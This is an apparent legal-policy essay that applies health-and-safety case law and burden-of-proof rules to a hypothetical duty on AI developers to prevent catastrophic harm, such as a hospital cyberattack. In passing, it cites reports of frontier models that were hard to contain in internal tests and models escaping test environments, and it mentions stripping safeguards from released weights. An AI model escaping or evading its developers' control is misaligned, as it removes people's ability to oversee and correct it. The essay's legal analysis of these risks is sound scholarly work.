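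This is the closest English precedent for an AI harm that has never happened. A developer that released a model after a worrying test could not escape conviction just because nobody misused it. But the danger of petrol was already well known at Exolum's trial, and an expert could describe each step from a damaged seal to a fireball. Legionnaires' disease had also killed people elsewhere before the bacteria were found in the museum's towers. Prosecutors could give similar evidence about AI and cyberattacks, since criminals have shut down hospital computers before. If the alleged danger was that a model would escape its developer's control and kill people, the prosecution's experts would mostly be describing steps that had happened only in tests.

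### Recognized hazards and the killer whale

American law makes more of what employers know. To prove a breach of the General Duty Clause, the government has to show that:

- a condition or activity in the workplace was a hazard to employees;
- the employer or its industry recognized the hazard;
- the hazard was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to;
- there was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

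"Likely" is less demanding than it sounds. In *National Realty* (1973), a case about a foreman who died riding on the side of a loader, the federal appeals court in Washington said that judges should largely defer to officials on likelihood, unless the harm would require "a freakish or utterly implausible concurrence of circumstances". This is similar to the English exclusion of fanciful risks.

The main issue in *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014) was whether the hazard was recognized. In 2010 Tilikum, a killer whale at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the water and killed her. The Labor Department cited SeaWorld for letting trainers work close to Tilikum and its other killer whales during shows without barriers or a minimum distance. SeaWorld replied that its training and safety protocols made the work safe enough. The same appeals court ruled against SeaWorld by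 two votes to one. Tilikum had been involved in a trainer's death in Canada in 1991, and SeaWorld had special rules for him. The majority treated those rules, and the company's reports of incidents with other whales, as evidence that it knew the animals were dangerous.

A safety framework could be used against a developer in the same way. If a developer's published framework set a danger threshold for cyberattacks, the developer could hardly deny that it recognized the hazard. This gives developers some reason to write and test less, but doing so would not fully protect them, because recognition by the rest of the industry is enough. Developers would gain even less from ignorance under the English duty to think about dangers that are not obvious.

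Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He argued that the department could not distinguish close contact with whales from tackling in American football or speeding in motor racing. In his view, the danger was part of the show, the trainers had accepted it, and the department's own precedents did not let it treat the normal activities of a dangerous industry as recognized hazards. AI developers could make the last argument too. A model that can find security flaws for hackers can also find them for the people who fix them, so the dangerous ability is part of the product. The rest of the dissent would not help developers much, because hospital patients, unlike the trainers, have not accepted the danger. The majority answered that SeaWorld could keep trainers at a distance and still put on its shows. Similarly, a developer could often add a safeguard and still sell its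 model.

### Significant risk and the benzene decision

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must meet a different threshold when it writes a detailed standard. In the 1970s it tried to cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. It had good evidence of cancer at much higher exposures but little at ten parts per million, so it assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. No opinion had a majority, but Justice John Paul Stevens's has become the accepted one. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, and that OSHA must first find that workers face a significant risk that a new rule can reduce.

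Stevens wrote that if the odds are one in a billion that a person will die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left the very wide range between these odds open, and said that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could choose cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. In 1987, after estimating the number of deaths, OSHA set the benzene limit at one part per million.

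Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the plurality's approach would leave workers to bear the risk whenever science could not yet measure it. His objection is much stronger for AI than it was for benzene. Researchers could at least count leukaemia cases among workers who had breathed benzene for years, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds of one.

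Stevens's examples also concern the danger to one person, which is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Suppose analysts estimate a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model will enable an attack killing a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. If the victims could be anywhere, however, the risk to each of the world's eight billion people is only about one in 80 million per year. A judge who considered only individual odds would find this much closer to the glass of water than to the benzene. A statute regulating AI should therefore specify that its risk threshold counts the total expected harm, or the chance of a disaster above a certain size.

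### What would show that a model poses a material risk

Test results would probably be the best evidence. A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model is much like the inspection that found bacteria in the cooling towers, because both reveal a source of danger before anyone is hurt. But testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The sample duty concerns exposure, so a developer could argue that the public is never exposed to the version tested. The prosecutor in *Exolum* argued that precautions matter only to the defence. If that is right, the developer would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough.

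Developers would also cite Porter's case and point out that no model has caused a catastrophe. Lord Justice Moses gave weight to the clean record in that case because countless children had used the same steps for years. His reasoning gives some support to developers of a model that millions of people have used for two years without serious harm, but not to developers of a more capable model released last week. The Luton Airport case also weakens the argument that criminals could get the same help from a search engine or a rival's model, though that argument may be relevant to how much difference a safeguard would make.

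In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Employees have since given more specific warnings. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable.

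How much these warnings would prove depends on the legal test. They are very good evidence that a company and its industry recognize a hazard, but weaker evidence that a particular model poses a material risk in the English sense. Exolum's managers could not escape liability by being confident, so by the same logic a developer's staff do not create a risk just by being worried. The supervisor's concern mattered in *Exolum* because of the reasons behind it, the smell and the changed ground. A court would likewise want the test logs behind the employees' fears, and investigators would mainly use a news report to work out which logs to ask for.

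A defendant accused of exposing people to biological weapons would probably rely on *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

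The trial is evidence that AI did not turn beginners into competent virologists in the summer of 2025, but it doesn't show that the risk is fanciful. Only about nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The participants were also novices, and a prosecutor might be more concerned about a trained biologist who gets stuck on one step. Above all, the models tested are now more than a year old. A developer that relied on the trial to release a much stronger model in December 2026 would be using evidence about a different product.

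### Extinction scenarios

Some people will object that a duty to prevent catastrophe has no limits. Anyone can imagine a chain of events in which a model leads to human extinction, and even a tiny chance of that seems to justify any precaution.

The word "fanciful" partly answers this. However terrible the harm, a prosecutor needs evidence that connects the model to it. A claim that a spam filter could take over the world would fail at once. A claim that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe would probably reach a jury if the model had already got out of a test environment and found new flaws in critical software, because at least some of the steps would have happened. Even if the prosecution proves a material risk of catastrophe, a court could still acquit the developer if it shows that it did everything reasonably practicable.

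The weakness of this answer is that no English court has said how improbable a danger must be before it is fanciful. Juries decide that, mostly in cases about machines and building sites. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths, which would justify quite expensive precautions even though the chance sounds fanciful. So the threshold could also excuse developers from cheap safeguards against remote but enormous harms. A legislature could avoid this by stating that the more people a danger could kill, the less likely it needs to be to count as a risk.

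### The hospital case

An English court would probably find a material risk in the hospital case. The developer's cyber tests, though mixed, had shown that the model might help hackers, and a jury could treat the attack as further evidence of the risk. The prosecution would not have to show that the developer could have predicted an attack on hospitals, since *Tangerine* requires at most that some danger of this kind was foreseeable.

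The harder issue would be whether "catastrophic" applied. If four patients died, the developer would say the harm was terrible but not catastrophic. The prosecution would answer that the offence is exposure to a risk, and that the same attack could have reached hundreds of hospitals. *Exolum* supports that answer, provided experts could explain how the attack would have spread.

Under an American test of recognition, the developer would argue that it knew about cyber misuse in general but not that this model was dangerous. But SeaWorld's liability covered its other killer whales as well as Tilikum, so a company's experience with similar dangers can be enough to show recognition. The developer also presumably ran the tests because it knew what hackers might do. An agency writing a rule to require the $20 million safeguard would have more trouble under the benzene decision. It could rely on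 mixed results and cautious assumptions, but it would need some estimate of how much harm the model might do and how much the rule would prevent.

Suppose that the tests had found nothing, and that the criminals used an ability nobody had thought to look for. Under *EGS* the risk existed from the day of release, and the developer would have to argue in its defence that it could not reasonably have discovered the risk. Under *Tangerine* the developer could also argue that there was no material risk, because nobody could have foreseen the danger. That argument would probably fail for an attack on hospital computers, since the industry has been testing for cyber misuse for years. It would have a better chance with a kind of harm that nobody had yet described.

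## Responsibility for harm done by other people

Even when a model clearly poses a material risk, its developer can point out that someone else did the harm. In the hospital case, criminals chose the target and ran the attack, perhaps through software that another company had built on the model. Defendants in safety prosecutions make the same argument when a contractor or customer causes an accident, and judges usually respond by asking how much control the defendant had. Judges disagree about whether a company without control owes no duty or a less demanding one.

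### Octel's tank and Baiada's chickens

In June 1990 Associated Octel shut down the chlorine plant at its chemical works in Ellesmere Port for annual maintenance and hired a small specialist firm, Resin Glass Products (RGP), to repair the lining of a tank. An RGP employee worked inside the tank by the light of an electric bulb on a lead. He had to clean the surface with acetone, a highly flammable solvent, which he kept in an old paint bucket he had found in a refuse bin. The bulb broke, the acetone caught fire, and he was badly burned. Prosecutors charged Octel under section 3(1) of the 1974 Act.

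Octel argued that the repair was RGP's business, because a company that hires an independent contractor doesn't control how the contractor works. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith rejected this. He said that if the maintenance of a company's plant injured a contractor's worker, there was "prima facie liability, subject to the defence of reasonable practicability" (quoted in the case summary *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd*). The House of Lords upheld the conviction in November 1996. It held that a contractor's activities at an employer's site could form part of the conduct of the employer's own undertaking, according to The Independent's *Employer guilty over injury to contractor* (1996).

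Lord Hoffmann, who gave the reasons, treated this as a question of fact. Repairing a tank at the company's own works is part of its undertaking, but cleaning its office curtains at a dry cleaner's is not. Where the work is part of the undertaking, the employer must agree with the contractor on whatever safety conditions are reasonably practicable. An employer that leaves them out of the contract can't then argue that it had no control.

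The Australian case of Baiada Poultry limits how far a company must use the control it has. Baiada processed chickens at a plant near Melbourne and hired separate firms to catch the birds and to truck them in. Mario Azzopardi, who ran the trucking firm and drove for it, died when a crate hit him. Another contractor's unlicensed employee was moving the crate with a forklift, according to the High Court of Australia's *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v. The Queen*. In 2009 a jury convicted Baiada of failing to provide safe equipment and systems of work.

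The law in the state of Victoria extends an employer's duty to its contractors' workers, but only for matters within the employer's control. Baiada had the right to give its contractors instructions. In 2012 the High Court of Australia set aside Baiada's conviction and ordered a new trial. The majority reasoned that this right showed only that Baiada could give instructions, and that the jury still had to decide whether doing so was reasonably practicable. The jury might have thought that hiring experienced firms was enough. According to a legal summary on the blog Workcover Victims (2012), hiring a contractor is most likely to be enough when the contractor knows more about the work than the company does and has its own safety system.

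### A tied court in Canada

The city of Sudbury, Ontario, hired Interpaving to repair a downtown water main. In September 2015 an Interpaving employee reversed a road grader through an intersection and killed a pedestrian. Provincial regulations required a fence between the work and the public, but there wasn't one. The city had inspectors on site to check the quality of the work, and prosecutors charged it as an "employer" that had failed to ensure the prescribed precautions were in place. The city replied that its contract gave Interpaving control of the whole project, according to MLT Aikins' *SCC rules owner can be employer of 3rd-party employees under OHS law*.

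The Supreme Court of Canada split four to four on the final appeal after a ninth judge stepped down. Under the court's rules, a tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place, so the city lost (Law360 Canada's *Tied SCC rules city liable as 'employer' for workplace safety breaches* (2023)).

Justice Martin and three colleagues held that prosecutors didn't need to prove that the city controlled the workers or the site. Control mattered only to the city's due diligence defence, that it had taken all reasonable care. In assessing that defence, a court could consider whether the city had delegated the work because it lacked the expertise, whether it had checked that Interpaving could do the job safely, and whether it had supervised the work. Canadian Occupational Safety's *The Supreme Court speaks* describes their approach as "belt and braces", in which several parties have the same duty so that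 if one fails, another may still prevent the accident.

Justices Rowe and O'Bonsawin would have held an employer responsible only for precautions connected with work it controls. Justice Côté thought Interpaving alone was responsible, because it had full control of the project (Mondaq's *Greater Sudbury begets greater responsibility*).

When the case returned to the lower courts, they acquitted the city on the due diligence defence. Achkar Law's *Owners, Employers, and OHSA Liability* describes control as central to that defence. The disagreement therefore made no difference to the city's final liability, but it did lead to years of litigation.

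### The owners of a volcano

The disagreement decided the New Zealand case. Whakaari, or White Island, is the country's most active volcano. It erupted on 9 December 2019 with 47 people on it, killing 22 and seriously injuring the rest. Three brothers had set up Whakaari Management Ltd (WML) to manage their family's island. The company sold licences to boat and helicopter operators, earning nearly NZ$1 million a year from them by 2019, but it had no staff on the island and ran no tours.

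All the tour operators pleaded guilty to safety offences. WML went to trial, and in 2023 Judge Thomas convicted it under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which applies to a business that "manages or controls" a workplace. The judge fined WML $1.045 million and ordered it to pay $4.88 million to the victims.

In *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand*, Justice Moore (2025) quashed the company's conviction. He found that legislators had worded section 37 to exclude owners who could merely decide who came onto their land. But he also saw that if only active managers owed the duty, a company could avoid it by doing nothing. He therefore asked whether the company had the practical power to actively control the workplace, even if it did not use that power.

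WML's licences set safety conditions but gave it little practical control over operators. Operators had to take independent advice on volcanic activity, have outside experts audit their safety plans, and equip visitors with hard hats and gas masks. But WML could end a licence only after a serious breach, and it had no practical way of finding out about one. It didn't learn how many people had visited until almost a month later, and it couldn't tell an operator to stay away on a particular day. Moore wrote that if WML had a duty to make the place safe, it needed "some levers to pull". He added that treating the safety conditions as proof of control would punish WML for imposing them, while a less responsible landowner would escape liability.

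Moore also held that WML would not have broken the duty even if it had owed one. It was entitled to think that the regional emergency managers had assessed the danger, and auditors approved by the regulator had twice passed the main tour operator. The audits had left out the risk of an eruption while tourists were on the island, but WML didn't know that. Judge Thomas thought that WML should have stopped trusting other people's assessments after an eruption one night in 2016, when the island was empty. Moore answered that the government's own agencies had reviewed the arrangements after that eruption and were satisfied with them.

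Moore accepted that a proper risk assessment by WML would probably have reduced the danger. In the ten weeks before the disaster, the government scientists who monitored the volcano had widened the zone that their own staff could not enter without approval, from 220 to 520 metres around the crater. WML could have learned of this by asking. On his reading, the law didn't require WML to do the assessment, even though it might have saved lives, because WML could reasonably leave it to others.

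The conviction remains overturned, according to the regulator, WorkSafe New Zealand. An amending Act of July 2026 will narrow section 37 further from April 2027, so that landowners generally owe no duty to recreational visitors, even if they charge a nominal fee (Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law*). The exemption doesn't apply where the recreation is part of the landowner's own business, so a company like WML, which made its money from the tours, might still have to rely on Moore's reasoning.

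### Does control create the duty or limit it?

On Moore's reading, a company without practical control owes no duty, a view the Canadian dissenters partly shared. Octel and Justice Martin's opinion support the other reading, that the company still owes the duty but its lack of control limits what it could reasonably have done. The choice affects who must prove control, since prosecutors normally have to prove the duty and the company may have to prove its defence. It also affects whether a company with little control has to think about the danger at all.

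Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Section 37 uses the word "controls", but section 3(1) doesn't. The sample duty copies section 3(1), so Octel is the better guide to it. But New Zealand has a provision much like section 3(1), and Judge Thomas read it narrowly in 2022 when he dismissed a charge against the agency that advised the public about the volcano, in *WorkSafe New Zealand v National Emergency Management Agency*. He distinguished the danger of carrying out work from the danger of what the work produces, such as advice. In 2025 the High Court essentially rejected that distinction in another case, according to Scoop's *Safe Business Solutions Limited V WorkSafe New Zealand*.

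If the narrow view had survived and British courts had adopted it, it could have greatly weakened a general duty on AI developers. A model is the product of a developer's work, so the developer might have been responsible for a fire in its data centre but not for anything its model helped a customer to do. The sample duty avoids this problem because it refers to the models themselves.

### Four ways to use a model

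**The developer's own interface.** When people use a model through the developer's website or app, the model runs on computers that the developer operates or rents. The developer can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns and close an account at once. WML could do nothing comparable, so even on Moore's reading the developer has control. A developer that promised customers not to look at their requests would know less, but by its own choice, and Moore didn't think a company should escape a duty by being passive.

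Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that passes its customers' requests to another firm's model. The model's developer can filter the answers, but it may not know who is asking or what other tools the assistant can use. If control creates the duty, a court would probably hold the developer responsible for the model's behaviour and the company responsible for checking its customers.

The developer's contract with that firm would not prove much about control by itself. Moore relied on an Australian case about a building site whose owner required the contractor to run a safety system and could end the contract if it didn't. The owner still lacked control, partly because it couldn't order work to stop immediately. A developer that can cut off the coding assistant within minutes has the power that the owner lacked. If the other firm runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the developer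 may have only its contract, which puts it in a position much closer to WML's.

If control only limits the duty, the court would ask the questions that Justice Martin suggested for Sudbury, such as whether the developer checked the firm beforehand and monitored it afterwards. The company in *Baiada* could argue that the hauliers and chicken catchers knew their jobs better than it did, but a developer usually knows more about its model than its customers do, so the case would help the developer less. The developer could reasonably rely on a bank to verify its own clients' identities, but not to discover that the model writes working malware.

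The sample duty binds only developers, so the firm that sells the coding assistant would owe nothing under it. British safety law has no such gap in the Octel case, because RGP was also an employer and had its own duties. A legislature that wanted overlapping duties of this kind would have to write a separate duty for firms that deploy models.

Some developers publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. After that, the developer can no longer control how the model is used. If a court required control on the day of the attack, a developer could escape the duty by giving up every means of preventing harm. This would be a worse incentive than the one that worried Moore, because WML had at least kept some conditions in its licences.

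It is better to look at the day of release, when the developer had complete control. The developer made its model and decided what to teach it, whereas the Buttle family didn't make the volcano. That difference weakens the defence its lawyers would base on Moore's view that merely granting access to land doesn't create a duty. Lord Hoffmann's point about contractors also applies, since a company that could have set conditions and chose not to can hardly rely on its later lack of control.

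Even if the developer had a duty to guard against misuse, it would not necessarily have to keep the weights private. Under *Baiada*, its power to withhold them shows only that withholding them was possible. Open release lets outside researchers study a model and lets small firms adapt it without paying for access, and a court would have to weigh those benefits against the risk. A court could more easily expect the developer to test, before publishing, how quickly a competent person could remove the safeguards, because the developer can't recall the weights if it gets the answer wrong.

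A developer may use a model for its own research and never release it. The developer then controls the model, the staff who use it and the computers it runs on, so it has a duty under both readings. The remaining dispute would be about whether anybody was at risk. Outsiders might be if the model could get out of its test environment or thieves could steal it.

Octel is relevant to AI developers because they often rent computing power. If a data-centre operator protected a developer's model weights poorly, the developer could not defend itself just by saying that security was the operator's job. Its defence might succeed if it showed that it had chosen an operator with more expertise than its own, agreed proper security terms and checked that the operator kept to them.

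### Criminals

Deliberate misuse is harder than these cases, because nobody at Octel, Baiada or Sudbury wanted the accident. English criminal law usually holds that when an adult freely and knowingly chooses to do something, earlier actors did not cause the result. In *R v Kennedy* (2007) the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who injected himself and died. A developer whose AI was used in a hospital attack could say that it was even further removed from the harm than Kennedy was, since it never met the attackers and forbade what they did. It could add that nobody prosecutes a locksmith's college when a graduate becomes a burglar, and that catching criminals is the job of the police.

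The strongest reply comes from a pollution case. The Empress Car Company kept diesel in its yard in a tank with an unlocked tap, and somebody opened the tap and let the oil run into a river. In 1998 the House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that one can't say who caused something under a legal rule without knowing what the rule is for. If the rule requires a company to guard against vandals, the company can't use a vandal as its excuse unless the vandal did something extraordinary. In *Kennedy* the Lords declined to apply this reasoning to manslaughter, but a duty to prevent catastrophic risk is much closer to a pollution law.

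The purpose of an AI duty would also fairly clearly include preventing harm done by other people. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois count expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk, and that risk depends on someone seeking such a weapon. A duty that excluded harm done by criminals would cover little besides accidents and models that escape human control.

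The offence would also be exposing people to a risk, which the developer may have done before any criminal logs in. In the Whakaari case, Moore asked whether WML's alleged failures would have been a substantial or significant cause of the exposure. That test doesn't require the defendant to have caused the eruption. English courts have also held companies responsible when outsiders contributed to the danger. Veolia could not escape conviction by blaming a bad driver, and Exolum had to protect its workers from a leak that thieves had started. The argument that a criminal caused the harm would carry more weight in a claim for damages, where the victim must link the developer's failure to the injury. Families are already bringing such claims over violence by chatbot users.

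None of this means that a developer guarantees its customers' good behaviour. Reasonable precautions do less to stop criminals who are more skilled and determined. A spy agency that spent a year getting past a developer's defences might well count as extraordinary, but ordinary extortionists who attack hospitals would not.

### The hospital case by each route

If the criminals used the developer's own interface, the developer owed a duty on either reading, and the trial would be about whether it should have paid $20 million for the extra safeguard. The answer would hardly change if the criminals used the coding assistant instead, provided that the developer could have built the safeguard into the model itself. The assistant's maker might also be at fault, but in *Octel* the contractor's carelessness didn't excuse the company that hired it.

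Prosecution would be harder if the developer had released the weights for download. The criminals could probably have removed the safeguard, so spending $20 million on it might have given very little protection. Prosecutors would have to argue that mixed test results obliged the developer to keep the weights private, which is a much greater demand than adding the safeguard. If the criminals had stolen a model that the developer used only internally, the security around the weights would matter more than the missing safeguard.

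The developer might also argue that it relied on government testers, who examined the model before release and raised no objection, much as WML relied on official agencies and approved auditors. At WML's trial, even the prosecution's experts accepted that a layperson could reasonably rely on the audits. But a frontier developer is not a layperson, and this one had mixed results from its own tests.

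## Who has to prove what

The developer in the hospital case holds the test results, the price of the safeguard and the internal emails about whether to buy it. Even if the court sees all of this evidence, experts might disagree about whether the safeguard would have stopped the attack. If the court is still unsure at the end of the trial, the side with the burden of proof loses. Britain, Australia, Canada, the United States and the European Union have placed that burden differently.

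### Section 40 and the reversing digger

British prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company owed the duty and exposed someone to a material risk. Section 40 of the 1974 Act then reverses the burden, and "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

These words could mean two things, as Henderson Chambers' *The reverse burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions* (2021) notes. The defendant might have a legal burden, and have to convince the jury that its claim is more likely true than not. Or it might have only a much lighter evidential burden, and need just enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution would then have to disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. One Crown Court judge read section 40 as imposing only an evidential burden, according to CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*.

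The Court of Appeal chose the heavier reading in *R v Davies* (2002). Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB digger had crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove he could not reasonably have done more, and the jury convicted him. On appeal he relied on the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. Lord Justice Tuckey accepted that section 40 cut into the presumption, because a defendant "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists". The state therefore had to justify it, and he considered three questions:

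- What must the prosecution prove before the burden moves to the defence?
- What must the accused prove, and is it something the accused knows or can easily find out?
- What threat to society is the law designed to combat?

Tuckey's answers favored the prosecution. Prosecutors still had to prove the duty and the exposure to risk. The case summary *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* quotes his remark that this is "not a formality", for example when nobody knows what caused an accident. A defendant knows what precautions he took and may show in any way he likes that they were enough. The Act protects people from the dangers of businesses whose owners chose to run them, probably for gain, and accepted regulation by doing so.

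He was also concerned that if prosecutors had to disprove the defence, trials would focus on what officials thought the defendant should have done, when Parliament wanted them to focus on what the defendant did. In complicated cases, which might be the most serious, the defendant could be the only one with the relevant expertise. Finally, Davies did not face prison.

### When the accident speaks for itself

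The House of Lords approved *Davies* in 2008 in *Chargot*, the case of the overturned dumper truck. Nobody saw the accident or established its precise cause. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, investigators found that the driver, Shaun Riley, was not wearing a seat belt and there had been no training, safety helmets or risk assessments. The companies' barrister argued that prosecutors had to identify and prove specific failures, because otherwise the defence had nothing definite to answer.

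Lord Hope disagreed. When someone is injured at work, he said, the accident normally shows that the employer failed to ensure safety, and the employer must then prove its defence. SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008) reports that the fines stood, at £75,000 and £100,000 for the two companies and £75,000 for a director of both.

But he thought that when nobody had been hurt, prosecutors had to identify the particular risk and prove how the company breached its duty. An AI law meant to prevent catastrophes would mostly operate before anyone was hurt, so prosecutors would usually have to meet this higher requirement.

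*Don't mention rights* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes a passage in which Lord Hope also compared employers with the defendants in two other cases. In one, the Lords had held that a legal burden on someone carrying drugs, who may have no idea what is in the bag, would undermine the presumption of innocence. In the other, they had allowed a legal burden on market traders accused of selling goods with false trade marks, who can reasonably be expected to check where their stock comes from. Lord Hope thought employers were more like the traders.

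### The challenge in the nursing-home case

In 2021 the company that ran the nursing home with the scalding bath tried to overturn *Davies*. Its barrister, Jamas Hodivala, argued that the Act required safety only so far as was reasonably practicable, so a company that had done everything reasonably practicable had committed no offence. He said section 40 therefore made the company disprove part of the offence. He also said the idea that safety offences are merely "regulatory" was too arbitrary a reason to weaken the presumption of innocence.

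His practical arguments were better. Whether a precaution was practicable does not depend on what the defendant knew, so an expert witness can testify to it. Both sides already call experts in almost every safety prosecution, and the regulator has wide powers to investigate. Prosecutors also carry the whole burden of proof when they accuse someone of causing death by dangerous driving, even though 160,597 people were injured on the roads in 2018. Lawyers for the director, who was on trial with the company, added that he could now go to prison, unlike Davies.

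The Court of Appeal called its answer "short and simple": the Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot*, and it had to follow their decision. The Lords decided *Chargot* after Parliament had introduced the prison term. The Court of Appeal did not examine most of Hodivala's arguments, so the Supreme Court could still accept them. Those arguments are quite strong in a case about a bath, because any competent heating engineer can explain what sort of valve it needed.

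### Naming the missing measure in Australia

Graeme Kirk was a director of a company that owned a farm in New South Wales. He knew nothing about farming and left the work to an experienced manager, Graham Palmer. In 2001 Palmer was using an all-terrain vehicle to take steel to fencing contractors when he left the road and drove down a steep hillside, for reasons nobody discovered. The vehicle overturned and killed him. A state court convicted Kirk and the company of safety offences.

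The charges mostly repeated the words of the statute. They alleged, for example, that the company had failed to provide safe systems of work and the necessary training, without identifying which system was missing or what Palmer should have been taught. In *Kirk v Industrial Relations Commission of New South Wales* (2010), the High Court of Australia quashed the convictions, holding that a charge must identify the measure the employer should have taken. Otherwise, the company had to show that no practicable measure could have removed the risks of using the vehicle, which the court did not think the legislature had intended.

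New South Wales had a reverse burden at the time, unlike the other Australian states, so after *Kirk* the prosecutor had to name a measure and the employer had to prove that it was not reasonably practicable. Australian ministers had agreed in 2009 that the prosecution should prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, according to the Workplace Relations Ministers' Council's *WRMC Response to Recommendations of the National Review into Model OHS Laws*. New South Wales soon made this change, which Colin Biggers & Paisley's *Employer duties framed in terms of reasonable practicability* calls dramatic, in a 2011 Act.

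The Australian drafters made some allowance for evidence that only the defendant has. Under a few lesser provisions of the model law, a person who fails to comply must produce evidence of a reasonable excuse, because nobody else could, according to Safe Work Australia's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2022). This is only an evidential burden, and it doesn't apply to the main safety duty.

Prosecutors have to work harder under these rules. Mondaq's *What must a safety regulator tell you about the charges* predicted that after *Kirk* investigations might take longer and rely more on experts. A gap in the evidence can still defeat a prosecution. In October 2025 Queensland's Court of Appeal overturned an employer's conviction over a worker's electrocution because the prosecution had not proved when the overhead power line had sagged far enough to endanger the workers (Hearsay, 2025). AI developers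 update their models often, so prosecutors could have similar trouble proving that the version on sale on a particular day had the dangerous ability.

### Due care in Canada and feasible steps in America

The Canadian rule comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, had hired a company to dispose of its refuse at a site beside a creek, and prosecutors charged the city with polluting the water. Justice Dickson created a category between crimes that require a guilty mind and offences that allow no excuse. In this category, the prosecution must prove the prohibited act beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused can then avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care. Canadian lawyers call this "strict liability", although in claims for damages that term generally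 means that taking reasonable care is no defence.

Dickson reasoned, much as Tuckey did, that it is fair to make the accused prove what it did to avoid the offence, because usually only the accused knows. The court has kept to this since, and Criminal Law Notebook quotes a 2006 judgment that gives the accused both the opportunity to prove due diligence and "the burden of doing so". In 1991, in *R v Wholesale Travel Group*, a case about misleading advertising, the court upheld the reverse burden by five votes to four even though the offence carried up to five years in prison. Unlike section 40, the Canadian defence does not require a company to show that every further precaution was impracticable, only that its whole system of care was reasonable.

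In the United States, most of the burden of proof falls on the government. In *National Realty*, the 1973 case about the foreman who died on the side of a loader, the company had a policy against riding on equipment, and the Labor Department argued that it had not enforced the policy well enough. The appeals court in Washington set aside the finding against the company. It held that the department must specify the steps the employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to be useful. The commission that hears these cases had suggested some improvements to the company's safety programme, but only after the hearing, when the company could no longer cross-examine anyone about them. In 2010, the Australian judges also objected that the charges against Kirk did not specify what he should have done.

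American officials have one advantage over Australian prosecutors. A citation under the General Duty Clause normally leads to a civil penalty, so officials only have to meet the civil standard of proof.

### A data breach in Bulgaria

European data protection law has a reverse burden of proof that applies in civil claims. In 2019 hackers broke into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and published the personal data of more than six million people. A woman identified as VB sued the agency for about €510 because she feared someone would misuse her data. A Bulgarian court dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

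The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view in December 2023, in case C-340/21, holding that the organisation that controls the data must prove its security was appropriate. The Court did not treat the successful attack as proof of poor security, so its rule is more generous to the defendant than Lord Hope's rule about accidents at work. But an organisation can't avoid paying damages just by pointing out that criminals carried out the attack. It has to prove that it was in no way responsible for the harm.

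This rule fits a claim over misuse of an AI model most closely of the five, because in VB's case hackers caused the harm and the evidence was inside the defendant's systems. VB could hardly have audited the tax agency, and the patients' families could not test the developer's model as it was on the day of the attack.

### The *Davies* reasons and frontier developers

Most of Tuckey's reasons apply better to a frontier developer than they did to Davies. The developer chose to train the model, expects to profit from it and knows that governments regard the technology as dangerous. It alone has the test logs, the model's training history and the estimates of what each safeguard would cost. Tuckey's concern about expertise is also more relevant here, because a regulator might have only a few staff who could say whether a proposed safeguard would work on a particular model, whereas any safety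 inspector understands a reversing digger.

However, rival companies, academics and government testers also know a lot about frontier models, and former employees can give evidence. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can examine the model. The argument from expertise is therefore strongest for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers.

A developer is more like the trader who ought to check his stock than the drug courier, because it built the model and can test it before release. The courier may not know what is in a bag that somebody else packed. A developer might still compare itself to the courier because nobody fully understands what a large model can do. That comparison would help it more if the best available tests could not detect the dangerous ability.

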